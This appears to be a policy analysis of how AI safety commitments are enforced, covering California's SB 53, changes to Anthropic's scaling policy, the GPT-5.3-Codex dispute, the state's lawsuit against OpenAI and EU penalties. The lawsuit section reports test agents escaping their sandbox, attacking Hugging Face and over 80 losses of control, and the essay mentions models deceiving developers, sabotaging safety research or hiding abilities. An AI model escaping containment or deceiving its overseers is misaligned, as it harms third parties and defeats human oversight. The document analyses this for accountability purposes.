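A written promise can be as definite as any regulation. If a developer promises in its framework to make ten attempts at each task and its logs show one, the attorney general does not need an expert on good testing to show a breach. The developer also cannot claim that it had no notice of the rule, because it wrote the rule itself. Employees can recognise a breach too, and SB 53 protects staff who work on risk if they report one to the attorney general.

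But the state can enforce each definite promise, so a cautious lawyer will advise the developer to make fewer. "We run ten attempts at each task" might become "we use multiple attempts where appropriate", which is nearly as vague as the LabMD order. A developer can also remove a promise altogether.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company treated as voluntary, had committed it since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

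The company justified this by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that evaluations had not shown clearly whether its models had crossed some of the policy's thresholds, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

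These are serious reasons, and the first supports regulation, since a law could make every developer pause at the same point. They also show why a promise is a poor substitute for that law. Anthropic gave up its commitment when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company, which is when the public would have needed it most.

California might not have been able to enforce the old commitment anyway, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another, as long as neither is misleading. Legislators could make promises harder to weaken by applying the old framework to any model already in training when the developer changes the framework.

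### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said the framework required extra safeguards at this risk level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

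OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It argued that it had complied because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It admitted that the framework was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

The Midas Project disputed both the finding and the interpretation. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The group pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the framework unambiguous.

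A court would have to decide what the framework meant and then whether the model had long-range autonomy. Deciding whether the model had that autonomy would involve two opposing experts, as in LabMD, but they would disagree about a measurement. The framework's meaning would be easier to settle in advance. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for frameworks, but legislators could add one, which would give developers a reason to write clearly before a release.

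The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public action on the accusation appears to have followed by early December 2026, so nobody knows how a court would interpret a developer's framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, had called a possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers. The dispute suggests that even a low requirement is hard to enforce when the developer controls both the framework's wording and the evidence.

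### What outsiders can tell about kept promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

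The scores reflect what companies disclose more than what they do, because the researchers could use only public evidence. A company that secured its models well but published nothing about it would have scored zero, and one that published a polished description of poor security might have scored well.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its July 2025 index that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism (its latest index covers nine companies). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain danger levels. The institute wants stricter regulation, which may affect the grades it gives, but outsiders can verify that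 a promise has changed by comparing two versions of the document.

Timing is also easy to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google said it had kept its commitments and had called the first release experimental. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company and its critics agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether the commitment covered it.

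None of these studies could establish whether a developer had run its tests properly, because that requires the test logs. Outside researchers have been unable to find this out in years of trying, but a regulator with the power to demand the logs could do so quickly.

### California turns to older laws

California brought its biggest case over AI testing so far on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over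 Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these reports do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The complaint's title page cites the state's public nuisance law and its unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Both are much older than SB 53. The state argues in part that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments when it did not. Consumer law can therefore hold a developer to its public statements even if no AI law makes them binding.

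OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed them.

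According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations. The law's definition, which the law firm Steptoe reproduces, also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit that deception, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. The state might have been able to argue that the incident qualified, but it would have had to prove both the deception and the increase in risk.

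OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A regulator could check compliance fairly easily, since monitoring leaves records.

Bonta also wants the court to order changes. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The LabMD ruling does not bind a California court, but its reasoning would be a good guide to drafting an order. An order to keep test computers off the internet would be much easier to enforce than an order to provide "adequate" safeguards.

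California complains that OpenAI's testing let agents attack other people's computers. A judge can rule on that without deciding whether the evaluation measured the models' abilities correctly, so the case won't resolve the issue of the 50 easy questions.

### Getting hold of the evidence

A regulator also has to find out what happened. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. To prove that a developer skipped a test, an attorney general would need much more than this, including logs and people who can read them. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert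 and "investigative technologists".

Enforcement of SB 53 depends almost entirely on the attorney general. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but Steptoe notes that the law gives private parties no right to enforce its other provisions, so a rival company or customer cannot sue under them.

Other officials have used general laws. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused users, according to the Associated Press. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The inquiry may end without charges. If it leads to an order, the FTC will have to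 make the terms specific enough to avoid the vagueness that led a court to throw out its order in LabMD.

Congress could still change what states may do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state AI laws less strict than the federal law. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

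The European Commission has the strongest tools. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, fine a provider for giving misleading answers and get access to a model to evaluate it. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. If a developer had tested its model with 50 easy questions, the Commission could order a better evaluation of its own without first having to show that the developer's test was unreasonable.

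According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies that stay outside the Code of Practice may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Meta refused to sign the Code, which avoids its paperwork but could mean answering more of the Commission's questions.

The Commission appears not to have fined any developer under these powers by early December 2026. A fine in the first four months would have been very fast, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. If a case reaches court, lawyers could also argue at length over what "state of the art" means in Article 55.

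### Thirteen minutes of revenue

The maximum penalties vary widely. In August 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's revenue was more than $40 billion a year, which is more than $76,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 2 seconds |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
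| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation | 39 minutes |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

The American totals depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the unfair competition penalties would total $400,000 for both defendants combined. If it counted each customer who relied on a misleading statement, 10 million such customers would bring the total to $25 billion for each defendant. SB 53 also leaves the court to decide how to count violations.

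Suppose that a developer that cares only about money would earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before its tests are finished. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. The maximum European fine for the $40 billion company would be $1.2 billion, so the developer would wait if it thought the chance of that fine was above about 4 per cent. Real companies also worry about their reputation, their staff and later lawsuits, and their executives may not want to break the law. Because the fine under SB 53 is so small, these other considerations provide most of the deterrence.

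Remedies that take away the benefit of a release matter more to companies this large. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state complains about. If a model brought in a quarter of the $40 billion, a 45-day emergency suspension under the FRONTIER Act would cost the company about $1.2 billion, as much as the largest European fine, and would protect the public while it lasted. But the government would need to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and 50 easy questions would provide little evidence of that.
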